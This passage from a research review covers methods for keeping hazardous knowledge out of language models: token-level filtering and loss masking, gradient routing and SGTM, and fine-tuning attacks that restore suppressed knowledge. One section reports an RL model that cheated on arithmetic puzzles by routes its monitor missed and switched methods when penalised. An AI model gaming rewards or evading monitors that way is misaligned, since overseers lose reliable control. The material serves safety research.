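Wang and colleagues also applied SLUNG to names, as a small-scale version of learning from copyrighted text without reproducing it. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers to questions about invented authors, and labelled only the tokens of the authors' names as high-risk. The model saw the questions only in the test, where another language model judged its answers.

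| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often repeated the name from the question, but the masked model almost never did, though nothing penalised it for this. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the masked model began "She is best known for" and correctly named her genre. The formula for masking predicts this, because when some training answers open with a name and others with a pronoun, only the pronouns count as targets.

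The model still learned which facts go with which name, because it had to predict those facts from context that included the name. But it gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the ordinarily trained model, so excluding the name as a training target did reduce what it learned.

The name labels were exact, and the model was still trained to predict the rest of each sentence. In the Reddit experiment, the mask covered whole sentences, including their harmless words. Wang and colleagues did not try sentence labels on the names or token labels on the insults, so we can't tell from the two experiments how much the finer labels helped. Names are also unusually easy to label because a list of them is enough, whereas an insult can consist entirely of words that are harmless elsewhere.

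One alternative to a list is to score tokens by their effect on the model. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does this for developers who fine-tune a safe model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. It ranks all the tokens in the dataset by how strongly they signal a loss of safety and masks a fixed share from the top, so an example may lose many targets or none. The paper reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than dropping whole examples, partly because examples that look harmless can contain a few tokens that weaken safety.

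## Filtering single tokens of medical text

Many medical words have other uses, so a word list can't pick out the tokens that teach a model medicine the way a list of names can find the tokens that identify an author. Rathi and Radford instead built a classifier that labels each token using the words on both sides of it. They then trained models on the same web text with either whole documents or single tokens filtered out, which makes their study the most direct comparison of the two units. They tested both loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens in the model's input, and token removal, which replaces them with a placeholder.

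### Why tokens, and why medicine

Two earlier results suggested that documents are too coarse a unit. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from scattered phrases. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions and found that the effect of single training tokens on a model's output varied widely within a document.

Medical text was also scattered across documents. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the web pages they used. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Dropping the flagged pages therefore removes as much other text as medical text, and leaves medical tokens in at least 59% of the original pages.

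Medicine stands in for dangerous knowledge because the models within the study's budget were too weak to show real dangerous abilities. The filter should spare biology, the neighbouring subject. The boundary between the two follows the content of medical exams, so diagnoses, drugs, human physiology and virology count as medical, while psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry do not. The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even the largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages.

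The choice of medicine may favour token filtering. Medicine appears in three-quarters of documents, so it is hard to remove by filtering whole documents. Instructions for making a weapon are much rarer and may be concentrated in a few technical papers, in which case removing whole documents would waste less text.

### From features to token labels

Nobody had a large collection of text with every medical token labelled, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to make one. This is the tool Castillo and colleagues used to split a model's internal activity into recognisable features.

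They started with an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for the open model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another classified the descriptions as medical or not. They then discarded features whose descriptions matched their activity poorly, leaving 600 medical features. Some responded to health information in general, and one responded to research on a single drug.

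A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features are four or more standard deviations above their usual activity. A single feature isn't enough because the broad ones also respond to biochemistry. A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if any of the 600 features is active on it at all, and this rule repeats until no labels change. In "insert the catheter", "catheter" might qualify by itself, and the label could then spread back to "the" and "insert".

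Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire pretraining collection would have cost too much. Rathi and Radford instead labelled 128,000 papers and web pages this way and trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of their tokens, half of them medical. An ordinary language model has read only the words before a token, so they trained two, one reading forwards and one backwards, with 224 million parameters each. The classifier joins the two models' representations of token i and takes a weighted sum:

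p(token i is medical) = σ( w · [forward representation, backward representation] + b )

The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Only the weights w and the constant b are learned from the medical labels.

On held-out web pages, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model of similar total size. The document classifier used the same pair of small models and reached 0.941, but its score measures agreement with a language model's verdict on whole documents, while the token classifier's score measures agreement with noisy feature-based labels on single tokens. If half of the text in flagged documents is not medical, even a document filter that caught every medical token would have a token-level F1 of only 0.67.

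Classifying a token takes the same amount of computation regardless of the size of the model being trained. By a rough calculation, classifying the data for a 1.8-billion-parameter model takes a little under 10% as much computation as training it. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the share would be below 0.2%.

### Medical loss against biology loss

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they varied the filters' thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and measured each model's loss on medical and biology papers. A good filter leaves the medical loss high and the biology loss low. For any given medical loss, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering.

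They then compared sizes by asking how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering, and both grew with model size. Training computation rises with roughly the square of a model's size when its data grows in proportion, as it did here. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore puts the largest model on a par with an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, and a 30-fold slowdown puts it on a par with one of about 330 million.

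The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. The smallest models in the series used about 1/890 of the computation of the largest, so a slowdown of 7,000 appears to extend the trend line well beyond the trained models. The test may also exaggerate the effect of token removal. A model trained with placeholders has rarely read medical words, and the test papers are full of them, so some of its high loss could come from unfamiliar words rather than missing medical knowledge.

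### Exam questions and free answers

Measuring loss also favours masking, because masking acts directly on the loss of medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored around chance on Indian medical entrance exams and US medical licensing questions. Models trained with token filtering scored lower than the model trained with document filtering on the licensing questions and the medical subjects of MMLU. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not fall noticeably in other subjects.

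To test free-form answers, the researchers used health questions that people commonly search for and had a language model judge each reply. They give two sets of figures for the drop after token filtering. In the text, the filtered model's replies were a quarter as likely as the unfiltered model's to be relevant and coherent, and a tenth as likely to be correct. In the chart caption, the drop is threefold for relevance and coherence and up to twentyfold for correctness. The paper has no table of the underlying scores, so the best estimate of the drop in correct answers is roughly ten- to twentyfold. The standard was lenient, since a reply counted as correct if its statements were true, even if they didn't answer the question.

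Answers to a question about how adults get botulism illustrate the filters' effects. The unfiltered model named the bacterium and contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering also named food but listed the wrong germs. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with token removal described it as the formation of a larger cell through cell division. Neither token-filtered model correctly identified what kind of thing botulism is, although the one trained with loss masking had received medical text as input throughout training.

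### Fine-tuning on medical papers

To test how easily someone with the weights could restore the knowledge, Rathi and Radford trained the models further on medical papers until they all predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, the unlearning method that Lee and colleagues also used as a comparison. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as much further training as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. The gap between masking and removal suggests that processing the masked text taught the models something that later helped them learn medicine.

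Token removal's advantage over document filtering is much smaller here than in the slowdown figures, where it was more than 200-fold. An attacker doesn't have to repeat the missing pretraining, because the model already knows English, chemistry and biology. The attack also took a smaller share of the pretraining data as models grew, even as the slowdown rose.

### A second team's comparison

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, rebuilt both kinds of filter and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on the same web collection. Their token filter was the removal version. The table shows how much loss increased relative to an unfiltered model. The question columns measure loss on the correct answer, so a higher number means a worse model. The last column gives the number of tokens of medical papers needed to bring the loss on such papers back to the unfiltered model's level.

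| Parameters | Filter | General text | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | Documents | −0.03 | +1.39 | +0.49 | 0.13M |
| 113M | Tokens | +0.02 | +2.39 | +0.80 | 0.16M |
| 224M | Documents | −0.02 | +1.24 | +0.30 | 0.12M |
| 224M | Tokens | +0.03 | +2.47 | +0.61 | 0.18M |
| 521M | Documents | −0.02 | +1.37 | +0.40 | 0.12M |
| 521M | Tokens | +0.03 | +2.61 | +0.72 | 0.18M |
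| 1,030M | Documents | −0.02 | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10M |
| 1,030M | Tokens | +0.06 | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23M |

Token removal suppressed medicine more than document filtering at every size, and an attacker needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as many tokens to undo the suppression. This effect is in the same direction as the earlier result but smaller. Token removal also damaged biology more. The ratio of medical to biological damage was almost the same for both filters at each size, so token removal appears here to be stronger than document filtering but no more precise.

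However, Glarou and Jaggi tested only one setting of each filter per model size, and they did not match the two filters. They set the document filter to catch 99% of medical documents, which meant discarding 20% of all tokens, while the token filter hid 15% (20% for the largest models). A document filter strong enough to reduce medical knowledge as much as token removal did might also have caused a larger loss of biology knowledge. Testing this would require a range of thresholds, like the one the original study used at 521 million parameters.

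The recovery figures are also coarse, because each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens. The document-filtered models recovered in about three steps and the token-filtered ones in four to six. Matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers did not restore the ability to answer medical questions. At 521 million parameters, the token-removal model's loss on those questions was still 2.34 higher than the unfiltered model's, and the document-filtered model's was 1.54 higher. The attack seems to restore the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it restores much medical knowledge, so the token counts probably understate how much protection is left.

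Glarou and Jaggi focused mainly on a third method. They filtered out medical documents and, once every 50 training steps, took a step that raised the model's loss on the most medical of them. With the largest model, an attacker then needed about 20 times as many tokens as after document filtering alone, though this was still only 2.09 million, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

They also compared penalising whole documents with penalising only the tokens labelled medical, using the 113-million-parameter model. The attack needed 3.05 times the resources it needed against filtering alone when they penalised whole documents, and 2.4 to 2.9 times when they penalised only medical tokens. About 71% of the tokens in the penalised documents were medical, so penalising only those tokens spared little benign text. In the toxic sentences of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, most of the penalty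 could fall on ordinary words.

### Why the gap widens with model size

The two trends with size seem to pull in opposite directions, since larger models lose more medical ability to a filter but need relatively less data to regain it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, derive both from one account of how a model learns a skill. They masked the targets for single skills, such as replying to check in chess, and compared models that had made equal progress on everything else. For each chess position, the odds that the model gives to a legal reply, relative to those from a fully trained model, are

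(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here f is the share of the skill's own targets left in training, and τ is how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, relative to what those targets teach. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.014. With every target masked, the relative odds fall from 13% to 1.4%, so the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widens. If the filter misses a tenth of the targets, the relative odds fall only from 22% to 11%, and they can't go below 10% however small τ becomes.

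General progress also reduces the training needed to add the skill later, because the model has already learned more of what the skill depends on. In the chess and web-text experiments, the training needed to regain a withheld skill fell about tenfold for each unit of progress, measured as the log odds of success in a model trained on the skill.

The formula predicted the results for chess, and for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model, without adjustment. For other skills, Marosi and Antal had to fit extra parameters, so the formula is at best a guide to medicine. They also compared the two units in chess, where the finer one again had an advantage, though a modest one. Dropping all but a small share of the games that contained a check delayed the skill by 78% to 87% as much as masking the replies until the same share was left.

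Neither trend covers very large models that are given the missing knowledge in their prompts. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become less effective again for models larger than those they tested, if such models can learn from a few passages the filter missed or from documents found by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues had already seen their filtered models use hazardous abstracts placed in the prompt.

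### Teaching the models to refuse

Filtering out a subject might leave a developer unable to control how the model responds to questions about it. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity, and Lee and colleagues think that a model must know the hazardous answer to refuse selectively. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer ordinary requests normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

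| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | about twice the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Loss masking | slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | no notable increase |
| Document filtering | only slightly more than for ordinary requests | many |

Token removal made it easier to teach the models to refuse, while document filtering made it harder. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, removal still did best and masking matched the unfiltered model. Document filtering lagged only slightly in this test and caused few refusals of ordinary requests, so its earlier poor result depends partly on how the model is taught to refuse.

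Their explanation is that the models learn to tell trained tokens from untrained ones. After token removal, words such as "thrombus" are almost new to the model, so it can refuse whenever a word is that unfamiliar. Toxic text gives no such signal, because insults use words that also appear in harmless sentences. The difference between removal and masking fits this explanation, since a model trained with masking has read the medical words many times. Document filtering also leaves many medical words in the data, though that doesn't explain why it did worse than no filtering.

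If a model recognises a subject only as unfamiliar, it shouldn't be able to tell that subject from another unfamiliar one. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their 61-million-parameter models. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical text about equally well in all the models, but were substantially worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in models trained with token filtering than in the others. A developer who filtered out all of virology might therefore be able to make a model refuse the whole subject, but would struggle to make it discuss vaccines while refusing questions about enhancing a pathogen.

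The refusal test also leaves out the most difficult questions. Its ordinary requests had nothing to do with medicine, and no test used biology questions, which share much of medicine's vocabulary. Lee and colleagues tested such neighbouring questions with their special token, but nobody has done so for a model trained with token removal.

### Wrong labels

A token filter depends on millions of small decisions, and Rathi and Radford measured how much mistakes matter by flipping some of the labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and a share r of its labels is flipped, the new error rate is

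error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The classifier was right about 89% of the time, so flipping a tenth of its labels raises the error from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective. Further errors did less damage because most of the filter's benefit was already gone.

Random flips are a harsh test in one respect, since they let through a little of every medical topic. But real classifiers make systematic mistakes, which random flips don't simulate. A classifier that misses a whole disease could score well on average and still leave the model's knowledge of that disease intact.

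Lowering the threshold is one remedy for a poor classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that a lower threshold raises the share of medical tokens filtered from 90% to 99% and the share of other tokens filtered from 5% to 40%. The remaining medical text falls by 90%, while the remaining other text falls by only 37%. A large model with enough data can learn most of its general abilities from what is left. In tests of loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave a better separation between medicine and other subjects as models grew, but they also made the models worse at all subjects. A developer who is short of good text or computation can lower the threshold only a little.

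### Labels from sentences and documents

Finding 600 suitable features may be impossible for a subject that the autoencoder's model barely knows. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the token classifiers they had trained on sentence or document labels. These classifiers agreed with the feature-based token labels only slightly less often than one trained on token labels. Models trained on text filtered by these classifiers showed slightly poorer separation between medicine and other subjects, and the difference grew with model size.

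Document labels work for training the classifier even though about half of the tokens in a medical document are not medical, probably because the errors cancel out. A word like "the" appears under both labels, so the classifier learns nothing from it, while "catheter" appears almost entirely under the medical label.

Token classifiers also learned better than document classifiers from labels made by a weaker classifier. The researchers trained a classifier built on a very small language model, used it to label new text, and trained a classifier built on a larger model on those labels. The second classifier was better than the first at classifying tokens but worse at classifying documents. This matters for dangerous subjects, where a developer may start with no reliable labels.

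Loss masking was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training than when they began it at the start. They suggest that a developer could use this by training a filtered model and then adding the missing material at the end for trusted users, without training a second model from scratch.

### Knowledge and influence

Even a perfect medical classifier would miss a statistics lesson that helps a model interpret drug trials. Rathi and Radford therefore suggest choosing tokens by their estimated influence on the unwanted ability instead of by their subject.

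Filtering by estimated influence has had mixed results. Coalson and colleagues used it successfully against toxic output. But an Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports that removing the 10% of 25,000 fine-tuning documents with the highest estimated influence on an unwanted behaviour worked no better than removing 10% at random. That experiment removed whole documents and targeted behaviours rather than knowledge. Estimating the influence of every token in a pretraining collection would take far more compute than running a small classifier, so filtering by subject matter is the practical choice for now.

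## Confining labelled text to removable parameters

A filter does nothing about the text it misses, which is one reason random label errors hurt token filtering so much. Developers can instead train on all the text but let labelled text change only a small, chosen part of the network. They then delete that part, hoping that it also holds most of what the model learned from text the labelling missed.

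### Choosing which parameters a text can change

A loss mask stops a token from training any parameter as a target. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to choose which parameters it trains. To find out how each parameter should change, training works backwards from the loss through the network. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a weight α, which the developer sets separately for each piece of text:

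routed gradient at v = Σ_u α(v, u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

Here v is a value inside the network, and the sum covers every value u computed directly from it. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the signal. The α weights apply only to the backward pass, so they don't change the model's prediction on that text.

Suppose a tiny model predicts a number by adding two parameters, a and b. The correct answer is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². Both parameters have the same gradient, so if they start at 0, ordinary training takes each to 0.5. Deleting b then removes only half of what the model learned. If the developer blocks the gradient to a, b rises to 1 while a stays at 0, so deleting b removes everything the model learned.

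Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the signal through only one dimension of the model's internal state in the middle layers. After training, that dimension was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They use the term "absorption" for this spread to related text.

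They then tried to remove stories about forests from a model with 28 million parameters. When only some of the forest stories had labels, deleting the chosen neurons removed more of the subject than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. The results were less clear in a virology test on a model with 700 million parameters. Routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", and then deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and then on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology papers and 0.03 higher on web text.

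### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In each layer, SGTM sets aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward block. How the model trains on a piece of text then depends on the text's label.

| Text | Parts used to predict it | Parts it updates |
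|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | all | removable |
| Unlabelled | all | all |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | kept | kept |

The step in the last row trains the model to work without the removable part. For text labelled as unwanted, SGTM computes the gradients normally, then sets the kept parameters' gradients to zero just before the update. The earlier version blocked gradients as they passed back through the network, which also distorted the gradients of other parameters and still let the unwanted text change some layers.

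Because the labels apply to whole documents, all 1,000 tokens of the chemical-plant article would train only the removable part. The finished model would gain no more from the article's 960 benign tokens than if a filter had dropped them. If SGTM achieves better removal than a filter with the same labels, the improvement must come from how it handles unlabelled unwanted text.

### Spanish stories with missing labels

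To control the labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. They left a random share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, and a filter would let these through.

When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any, while the filtered model was clearly better at it. The SGTM model was also worse at English, finishing about as good as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through training. The researchers then varied how much Spanish the simulated classifier caught and how much English it flagged by mistake. SGTM suppressed Spanish more than filtering did at most settings where the classifier missed some Spanish, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught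 40% to 80% of it.

They measured leakage into the kept parameters by comparing SGTM with ordinary models trained on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the text it misses trains the whole model. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

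Shilov and colleagues see this trend as encouraging for larger models. But the largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the same percentage of unlabelled Spanish contained far more tokens. A lower leakage rate doesn't necessarily mean that less Spanish leaked in total. The measure also uses raw losses, which may make leakage look lower than it is, because deleting parameters can make the relevant words artificially improbable. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers first adjust the models' output probabilities to correct for this.

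### Biology on Wikipedia

The second experiment used a real classifier, Wikipedia's own, to label each article by topic. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, but articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

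The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM left the model with the least knowledge of biology. The filters improved general knowledge because they freed computation for training on other articles, whereas SGTM uses that computation to train parameters that the developer will delete.

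Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the better trade-off because its biology loss is higher at any given loss on other subjects. But they compare a finished SGTM model with filtered models stopped partway through training. For the same computation, switching from the weak filter to SGTM reduces the model's remaining biology knowledge from the equivalent of 5% of a training run to 1%, but also removes a good deal of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. The researchers found similar results when they removed military history instead.

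The researchers also trained the finished models further on a mixture that was half biology. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU returned to the unfiltered model's biology loss after 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models took 350, or 92 million biology tokens. SGTM's poorer general ability may have slowed its recovery. SGTM took about the same number of steps as a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early to match SGTM's general knowledge, and it recovered faster at first. SGTM therefore resists further training about as well as filtering does.

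### Why missed text might follow labelled text

Cloud and colleagues explain absorption as follows. Training on labelled text first creates useful features in the removable parameters. Those features then help predict related unlabelled text, which reduces the prediction error on that text and so weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, similarly argues that training does not push a model to store the information twice.

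The two-parameter model shows how this could work. Once labelled text has raised b to 1, the error is zero, and unlabelled text no longer changes a. Even if a fifth of the text is unlabelled throughout training, a ends at only about 0.17 and b at 0.83, because only that fifth updates a while all of the text updates b. With a filter instead, there would be no b, and the missed fifth would eventually raise a to 1.

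Absorption requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption with DEMix, an older method that uses separate modules for different kinds of text and turns on only one at a time.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, distinguish two possible effects, which may occur together. The removable parameters may make the unwanted text less surprising to the model, which shrinks every update, as an inoculation prompt might. The removable parameters may also take a larger share of each update, which the researchers call absorption.

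Shilov and colleagues looked for the second effect by measuring updates relative to the size of the parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the removable parameters much more than English text did. But both languages changed the kept parameters by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with leakage below 2% unless the direction of the updates matters more than their size. In small exploratory tests, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported, and consider their own evidence for absorption weak.

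*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides better indirect evidence. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each restricted subject and lets some labelled batches update the kept parameters as well. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, 30% of the labelled batches updated the kept parameters. With the modules removed, the model was still no better at the restricted topics than a model trained on filtered data. Its loss matched that of an ordinary model 77% of the way through training, and the filtered model's loss matched that of an ordinary model at 78%. The active module must have greatly reduced what the kept parameters learned from those batches, though the result doesn't show which of the two effects was responsible.

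### Errors that are not random

Roland and colleagues also removed half of the labels for an 800-million-parameter model trained on web text, code and scientific papers. After the removable parameters were deleted, the model's loss on restricted subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the loss matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

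In that test and in the Spanish one, labels were missing at random, so the labelled text covered much the same material as the missed text. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text. For example, a classifier trained on papers might miss informal laboratory advice. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open problem.

Ward and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors in reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model could cheat on arithmetic puzzles in three ways, but a monitor detected only one of them. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model switched to another method and cheated on about 26% of attempts. When they instead let the detected attempts update only a removable part of the model, it almost never cheated after they deleted that part.

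But this was mainly because the model was already earning rewards from the detected way of cheating and never took up the others. Pretraining text is fixed, so documents that the labelling missed would still be there. A more relevant result comes from some of the team's six toy tasks, where undetected cheating continued throughout training and deleting the removable parameters still suppressed it. Ward and colleagues warn that the technique fails if what these parameters learn from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

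### Larger models and other units

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. At every size, removing modules had about the same effect as filtering, although the researchers trained each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once. As with token filtering, the gap between these models and unfiltered ones widened with size, but larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects.

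When labels are complete, GRAM's main advantage is that it needs fewer training runs. One run produced the five combinations of subjects that the researchers tested, while filtering needed five. Adding the restricted subjects to a filtered model afterwards with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, worked about as well. This method lost its advantage when half the labels were missing, and its results got worse when several adapters were active together.

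Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, object that a separate set of parameters for each source can't scale to millions of sources. In each layer of their 1-billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are always active, and each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles also activates its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Without an article's combination, the model lost most facts found only in that article but kept facts that other articles shared. They suggest that an article's own neurons learn its unique facts first because fewer other documents interfere with them. The method suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but a hazardous instruction repeated on several pages would remain in the model unless the developer treated those pages as a single source.

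*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies gradient masking to an existing mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can delete, then uses RMU to unlearn what remains in the original parameters.

None of these experiments includes a token filter, so they don't show whether SGTM would beat one. Rathi and Radford contrast gradient routing, which relies on the model's own representations, with filtering by an external classifier. But SGTM also needs a classifier to supply its first labels. A fair comparison would use the same token labels for both methods. In the chemical-plant article, routing only the 40 hazardous tokens would let the other 960 train the whole network. Cloud and colleagues already routed single tokens in their virology test,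 but they chose them from a fixed list without considering the surrounding words.

### What the weights hold before deletion

The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights until the developer deletes the removable parameters. The developer could offer the full model only to trusted users, but anyone who stole its weights would get the hazardous knowledge too.

The standard SGTM settings are poorly suited to such a service. Even before deletion, an unfiltered model could have matched the Wikipedia model on biology with 85% less computation. Shilov and colleagues reduced this figure to 30% by enlarging the removable part and letting biology text update some shared parameters. After deletion, however, the figure was 88%, so the model retained more biology than with the weak filter.

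Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, as with models trained on filtered data. Their experiments and those of Roland and colleagues measure prediction loss rather than success at dangerous tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied it to its Claude models and cautions that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation or spread the restricted knowledge back into the kept parameters.

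## What a model still learns from masked tokens

A loss mask, like gradient routing, leaves unwanted text in the model's input, and Rathi and Radford's masked models relearned medicine sooner than their token-removal models. Experiments from 2026 examine what models learn from masked tokens, using deliberately wrong words, secret codes and transcripts of AI agents that made mistakes.

### Masks for efficiency and against copying

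Two methods from 2024 masked tokens for reasons other than safety. Rho-1, from Lin and colleagues, aims to spend training on the tokens that teach the most. It scores each token by

excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under a reference model trained on curated text

and trains only on tokens with a high score. If the model's loss on a token is 4 and the reference model's is 1, the excess is 3, so there is something left to learn. A garbled word might have a loss of 9 under both models. Its excess is 0, and Rho-1 skips it.

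Hans and colleagues designed the goldfish loss to stop models from reciting their training data. It masks about one token in k, chosen by a fixed calculation on the preceding tokens, so the same tokens are masked in every copy of a passage. If the masking were random, a token masked in one copy could be a target in another.

With k at 4, masking would remove about ten of the 40 training targets in the chemical-plant article's hazardous passage. If the model guessed each of those ten tokens correctly half the time, it would recite the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts. But it would still have trained on the other 30 tokens, which is probably enough to learn the substance of the instruction.

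### Wrong words as targets and as context

Both methods act only on a token's own loss. To test how much this leaves out, Yuan and colleagues deliberately replaced about 10% of 9 billion tokens of web text with wrong ones and trained a 774-million-parameter model on the result. In separate runs, the wrong tokens appeared only as targets, only as context, or as both. They measured the damage as the increase in loss on clean text compared with a model trained on undamaged text.

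The wrong tokens were either random, drawn from anywhere in the vocabulary, or predictable, drawn from a small language model's 10th to 50th most likely guesses given the preceding text. In "The plant opened in 1962", a random replacement might give "The plant violin in 1962" and a predictable one "The plant closed in 1962". A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

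Predictable and random wrong tokens did similar damage when they appeared as both targets and context. Predictable tokens did less damage than random ones as targets alone, and more as context alone. The same reversal appeared in a second family of models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and in existing models given further training. In those tests, with 10% of tokens replaced, predictable tokens did 0.06 to 0.09 less damage than random ones as targets and 0.04 to 0.07 more as context.

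A short calculation makes the result for targets plausible. If a tenth of the targets are wrong, a model that fits its training data perfectly learns

p′(x) = 0.9 · p(x) + 0.1 · q(x)

where p is the true distribution of the next word and q is the distribution of the wrong words. Random words spread q so thinly that each correct word simply loses a tenth of its probability, which adds about 0.105 to the loss. Predictable words put some of that probability back on words that are often correct, so the loss rises less.

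To explain the result for context, Yuan and colleagues built four sets of replacements, combining a good or bad fit to the preceding text with a good or bad fit to the next 16 tokens. When the replacements were targets, those that fitted the preceding text did less damage, whether or not they fitted what followed. When they were context, a better fit to the preceding text helped slightly if the word also fitted what followed, and did more damage if it didn't. For example, if "closed" is a replacement, "The plant closed in 1962 and hired 300 workers" trains a model to expect hiring after a closure. A model can perhaps learn to ignore "violin" because it is obviously out of place, but "closed" fits the text before it.

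Text written by a language model has a similar weakness, because the model picks each word to fit what came before. Yuan and colleagues had a model continue human text for 32 tokens and then returned to the human original. When the model always picked its most likely word, the loss on the first human token afterwards rose by 9.6, compared with 6.4 after 32 random tokens. In training, generated passages did more damage than random ones as context but less as targets, and less overall when they served as both. These results suggest that developers who replace harmful passages with generated text should give the rewriting model the text that follows the passage as well as the text that precedes it.

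### A mask and a flag with perfect labels

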